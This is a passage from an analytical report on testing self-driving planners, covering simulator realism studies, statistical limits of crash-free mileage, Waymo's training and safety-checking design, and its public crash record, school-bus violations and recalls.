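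Among NAVSIM's sub-scores, progress had the strongest correlation with the closed-loop score (0.83) and avoiding collisions the weakest (0.45). All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, a range too narrow for the weak correlation to show that collisions matter less. SafeDrive, the most careful planner by NAVSIM's safety measures, came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving.

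Published studies support using NAVSIM's score to predict closed-loop rankings, including across different designs. The score predicts the level of performance much less well, as the turning tests in *LaWanle* showed. In all of these studies, the closed-loop results come from another simulator.

### The same policy on the road and in simulation

A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, and one that produces failures that would not happen on the road makes engineers waste time on false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulated and real tests. Most of the studies concentrate on one part of the problem, such as camera images or the movements of other traffic, and only 22 address the system as a whole. Making one part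 more realistic doesn't by itself show that a policy would pass and fail the same tests in simulation and in reality.

The most direct check is to run the same policy through the same situation on the road and in simulation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA in *Sim2Val*, using sensor recordings to reconstruct 138 drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads in a simulator. The correlation between road and simulation was above 0.9 for both the car's closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the lane centre.

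They used this agreement to save road tests. Their method takes the average from the real drives and corrects it using a larger set of simulated ones. If the simulated drives that happen to have a real counterpart are slightly easier than simulated drives in general, the real drives were probably easier than usual too, and the method adjusts for that. With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and a correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate shrinks to a fraction

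1 − ρ²k / (k + n)

of what it would be without simulation. For the distance to other vehicles at intersections, n was 138, k was 781 and ρ was 0.995, which gives 0.16. The measured fraction was 0.17, so the 138 drives were as informative as about 807 real drives alone. The simulator can even be consistently wrong by a metre without spoiling the estimate, because the real drives set the level.

This is good published evidence that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving, at least for two measures and one company's policy. But some of the correlation comes from the scenes rather than the policy. At a crowded junction, the nearest car is close both on the road and in simulation, almost regardless of how the policy drives. Because the experiment tested only one policy, it can't show whether the better of two policies would also score better in simulation.

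Simulated and real results can also agree poorly. Luo and colleagues compared a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands with those in its simulator and found a correlation of only 0.07.

Kadian and colleagues tested whether simulator rankings carry over to real indoor robots. According to *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), they ran nine navigation policies in a laboratory and in a simulated copy made from a scan. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order. After the team adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. A ranking from an unadjusted simulator can therefore be unreliable even when the copy of the building is accurate. There seems to be no comparable public test of many policies for full-size cars in city traffic.

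Errors in the vehicle model can be just as specific. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured a vehicle, apparently a small-scale one, that turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, while its simulated copy turned left with a radius of 0.98 metres. The copy's right turns were only 0.16 metres too tight, so a test made up mostly of right turns would have missed the problem.

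### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, has published the best-known figure for a simulator's realism. In Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, its founder describes how the company records a real drive, builds a digital copy of the scene and lets the same version of the driving software drive in it. The simulator generates the sensor data and moves the other vehicles, which can react. Waabi then compares the two paths:

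realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The average over its tests was 99.7%.

Urtasun gives a good reason for comparing each real drive with its simulated counterpart. A simulator can match the overall number of hard braking events and still be wrong about every one of them. The real vehicle might brake for pieces of tyre on the motorway, while the simulated one brakes for pedestrians who aren't there. Benchmarks that compare only overall distributions, as the Sim Agents Challenge does for speed and acceleration, can miss these errors.

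But Waabi measured its own simulator, and it hasn't said how many tests it ran, how much the results varied, or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a lorry that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres off on average and still score 99.7%. The score also doesn't distinguish an error of that size along the lane, which would usually be harmless, from a sideways one, which could put the lorry partly in the next lane.

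Urtasun's five examples, which score between 99.0 and 99.8%, are all lane changes, merges or motorway exits. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company has run its lorries on roads in Texas since 2023. The figure is therefore weak evidence about cars driving among pedestrians and cyclists in a city. An average also hides rare cases. If 999 drives matched perfectly and in one the simulated lorry stopped while the real one hit something, the score could still be above 99.9%. A single average is much too weak to support Urtasun's claim that the result is "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful.

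Waymo has published even less. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the company says internal benchmarks show its world model "embodies the highest level of realism to date". Waymo gives no score or method, so outsiders can't compare the claim with Waabi's. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that developers should not use simulated data both to build such models and to validate them. Paired road tests partly answer this objection because the real drive provides an independent check.

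### How many crash-free miles are enough?

Even a perfectly realistic simulator needs an enormous number of ordinary scenes to say anything about rare crashes. Suppose a policy crashes in a share p of scenes. If the scenes are independent, the chance of no crash in n scenes is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each of n independent scenes has probability p of a crash, the chance of seeing no crashes is 5% when np is about 3. After n scenes without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If there is one crash, the bound rises to 4.7/n.

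A planner that completed all 1,118 scenes in the nuPlan test without a crash would have driven for about 4.7 hours. By the rule of three, that result would show only that it crashes less than once in 373 scenes, or about once every hour and a half. Waymax's evaluation set has about 44,000 scenes of eight simulated seconds each. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a planner that drove them all without a crash would cover about 2,450 miles, which would rule out only crash rates above about one per 800 miles.

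Human drivers do far better than that. Urtasun puts their rate at roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and one death per 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has a lower rate of fatal crashes than humans, a developer would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That is a year's driving for 3,000 lorries at 100,000 miles each, or about 2.9 billion scenes of 15 seconds at 25 miles per hour. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that changes to the software can require new evidence.

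Simulators can supply the miles. GIGAFLOW simulated more than three times that distance in under ten days. But the bound then applies only to the simulated world. If real cars crash once every million miles because of something the simulator leaves out, such as glare that hides a cyclist, a billion simulated miles would contain no such crashes.

Developers can test fewer scenes by concentrating on dangerous ones. Suppose nearly all fatal crashes occur in one type of situation that makes up one in 100,000 ordinary scenes. If a policy gets through 30,000 examples of it without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate in that situation is below one in 10,000. Its overall rate is then below one in a billion scenes, or about one per 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour. This takes 30,000 tests instead of 3 billion, but the developer has to know how common the situation is and be sure that the simulator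 reproduces it accurately and that no other situation is as dangerous.

Paired tests could check the simulator in such situations, but real crashes are rare and too harmful to cause on purpose. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. Their method relies on an estimate of how closely simulated and real results agree, and paired drives without crashes can't provide that estimate for crashes. No published study seems to compare a policy's simulated rate of serious crashes with its rate on real roads.

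## What the record on public roads shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. The learned planner is only one part of the system that drove those miles.

### How Waymo combines the parts

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post, describes one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, with three main parts. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and picks out objects. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to take another route if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even when the lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and to plan the car's path.

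Waymo adapts this model to three jobs. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic grades the driving. This Critic looks for bad driving, unlike the critic in an actor-critic method, which estimates future rewards. The adapted models are too large to run in a car or through hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller student models to imitate these teacher models, a process called distillation.

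The Driver learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts from real trips:

1. The Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and adds it to the training data.
3. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
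4. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review.

The outer loop resembles DAgger, but Waymo doesn't explain who or what supplies the better behaviour.

On the road, a separate layer of software checks every path the Driver proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses AI rather than fixed rules alone, and Waymo lists reinforcement learning among its techniques.

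It is also unclear how independent the layer is, because in the December post the foundation model's decoder supplies some of the signals for checking paths. If the model failed to detect a cyclist, the check might miss the cyclist too unless it had another source of information. Waymo says the Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", but both come from the same foundation model and may make some of the same mistakes.

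### Human data that comes from robotaxis

Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving to train its driving system, but its autonomous miles now far exceed its manual ones. Its 2025 scaling study used 447,000 hours of manual driving, or about 11 million miles if the average speed was 25 miles per hour. Its robotaxis have driven about 24 times that distance.

A policy that imitates the newer recordings partly imitates earlier versions of Waymo's software. The recordings are useful because they show how the software recovers from its own mistakes. But a recurring fault that the Critic fails to flag could pass from one version to the next, and the recordings no longer show what a person would have done in the car's place.

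Recordings from Waymo's robotaxis contain a great deal of human behaviour, because people drive most of the other cars. They show how those drivers respond when a robotaxi waits, hesitates or pulls out. Neither recordings of manual driving nor self-play can provide this, so it may be the most valuable human data that Waymo now collects.

### Training details that companies keep private

Waymo has not published the Driver's rewards, the split between imitation and reinforcement learning in its training, or any experiment that removes either method from the deployed system. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the head of the company's machine learning platform, describes the process only as "multi-stage training". The best public evidence on how Waymo combines the two methods is still its 2022 experiment, which compared research policies in simulation.

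Other companies also describe combining imitation and reinforcement learning. Zoox used both in published experiments, but these don't show how it trains the software in its robotaxis. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on its driving model Alpamayo-R1 describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, which partly rewards the model for planning a path that matches its written reasoning. These accounts suggest that the combination is common in industry, but they don't show how much each method contributes to safety on the road.

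### Crashes per mile

American operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most.

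Both rates count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one vehicle in a crash for every 100 miles. An analyst who counted crashes for humans and vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look up to twice as dangerous as it is.

The table shows Waymo's results for 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals are approximate and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, because the human benchmark covers so many miles that chance hardly affects it.

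| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 | 85–99 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 | 77–85 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 | 79–85 |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. Before the latest figures, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo applied the method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). The result for serious injuries was much less certain then, because it was based on only two Waymo crashes, according to the counts reproduced in Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025). The reduction was 85%, and a third crash would have brought it below 80%.

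Total crash counts are a poor guide to safety while a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Police reports miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to make up for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for the other two outcomes, which probably understates its advantage there.

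The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its cars' effect on present traffic, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. That is reasonable, but an 82% reduction compared with the average driver could be much smaller compared with a careful one. The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, from its work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even newer human-driven cars.

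Deaths are too rare to compare separately. Human drivers cause roughly one per 100 million miles, so they would cause fewer than three over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo includes fatal crashes in the category of serious injury or death and plans to report them separately.

Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same areas, but it limits the result to surface streets in a few cities with hardly any snow.

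### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, though Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports.

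Before 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They chose 22% of 736 crashes from several companies, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human. The 68% reduction depends on that judgement. If they had counted 50% more crashes, the reduction would still have been about 52%.

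The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and the studies cover different periods and use different benchmarks. But they suggest that robotaxis there avoid injuries better than they avoid minor collisions.

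IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless miles. It warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The independent study covers less than a fifth of the distance Waymo has now driven.

### Do empty cars explain the difference?

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver.

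Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports on all companies' driverless cars to estimate how much empty cars lower the share of crashes with injuries. In a sample of 167 crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car and in 14% of those without. The overall share was 28%, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars narrows the gap from 38 to 22 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

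These shares are measured per crash, but they allow a rough check on Waymo's rate per mile. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's total injury crashes would rise by a factor of 0.44/0.28, or about 1.56, from 183 to about 285. That is still 72% below the benchmark. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would leave a reduction of about 59%. These figures are approximate because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed, and Jang's data end in 2024.

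Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better because they have no occupants to injure, but they can't explain most of the difference. Waymo's best evidence for this is its data on airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did.

### What kinds of crash remain?

Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

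In Jang's analysis, driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes, its cars hit the vehicle ahead in nine or ten of them and were hit from behind in about 79. Human drivers would have had about 85 crashes of each kind.

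This estimate combines two datasets, but it suggests that nearly all the improvement comes from how the robotaxis follow other cars. It also gives no sign that unexpected braking by robotaxis causes many extra injuries. Real drivers can brake, unlike replayed cars, but crashes from behind still make up a large share of injury crashes.

Automated vehicles seem to handle unprotected left turns well on the road, although these turns can go wrong in many ways in simulation. Jang found that collisions between a turning vehicle and one crossing its path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The first share was between 23% and 46% of the second, depending on which crashes counted as serious. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' written descriptions, and its classifications matched the coded fields in about 74% of cases. Jang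 had no direct way to check the model's accuracy on this type of crash, but it would have had to miss more than half of them to produce the difference by mistake.

Towing records in federal crash data can also make driverless cars' crashes look more serious than they were. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Jang attributes this to companies recovering cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even after minor damage. When every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing appears to account for ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. The driverless cars' share falls to zero when only tows of the other vehicle count.

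### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). By the time Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, it had updated the software on all the affected cars. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

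Waymo's update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate for 2,895 cars. The defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished the update.

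Violations did not necessarily become more frequent, because the fleet was also driving many more miles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator's filing hides the total count, so the public can't calculate a rate. Still, repeated violations after the update are good evidence that it did not fully work. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

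Nobody has shown publicly whether learned behaviour is the cause. A car that slows down and then drives on has probably detected the bus. It may have lost track of the stop arm, misjudged when it was allowed to go, or copied drivers who passed illegally. The fault could be in a learned model, but it could also be in a hand-written rule or the layer that checks traffic laws. NHTSA is investigating the causes and has not reached a finding.

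Crash statistics don't count a dangerous manoeuvre like this one, passing a school bus, unless the car hits someone. Most of the public simulators would miss it too, because their buses are only boxes on a map, with no stop arms or flashing lights.

### Earlier recalls

An earlier failure more clearly involved prediction. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, and in February 2024 it recalled the software on 444 cars. Waymo has long used learned models to predict the movements of other road users, and such an unusual tow rarely appears in recordings, so a learned model may well have made the error. But Waymo didn't say which component failed.

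In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Such a crash could happen because the car fails to detect a thin chain, its planner treats a closed gate as passable, or a check misses the collision. The recall established that the system as a whole had failed, but not whether imitation or reinforcement learning was at fault.

### Why fleet data can't credit one part

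Good results are as hard to attribute to one part of the system as failures are. Suppose one planner proposes 100 dangerous paths per million miles and its checking layer misses 1% of them, while another proposes only ten but its checking layer misses 10%. If every missed path causes a crash, both systems crash once per million miles, although the second planner proposes a tenth as many dangerous paths. Waymo's results may also reflect its lidar, detailed maps and remote staff who can supply information in confusing situations, as well as the absence of drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone.

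Waymo's record also covers many versions of the software. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles come from the first half of 2026, while the earliest come from software that is now years out of date. The Driver, Simulator and Critic that the company described in December 2025 therefore can't account for the whole record. Comparing older and newer versions would isolate the effect of the training method only if Waymo had changed nothing else.

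A direct test would give half the fleet a planner trained with reinforcement learning and the other half one trained without it, and keep everything else the same. The distance needed depends on the size of the effect. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each half would need to drive about 75 million miles to have a good chance of detecting a 50% reduction. Waymo drives the combined 150 million miles in about nine months. Detecting a 20% reduction would take more than a billion miles in all, or about five years, and half the fleet would be using a planner that its developers expected to be worse.

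Counts of the paths that the checking layer rejects could provide an answer sooner, because dangerous proposals should be much more common than crashes, but Waymo doesn't publish these counts.
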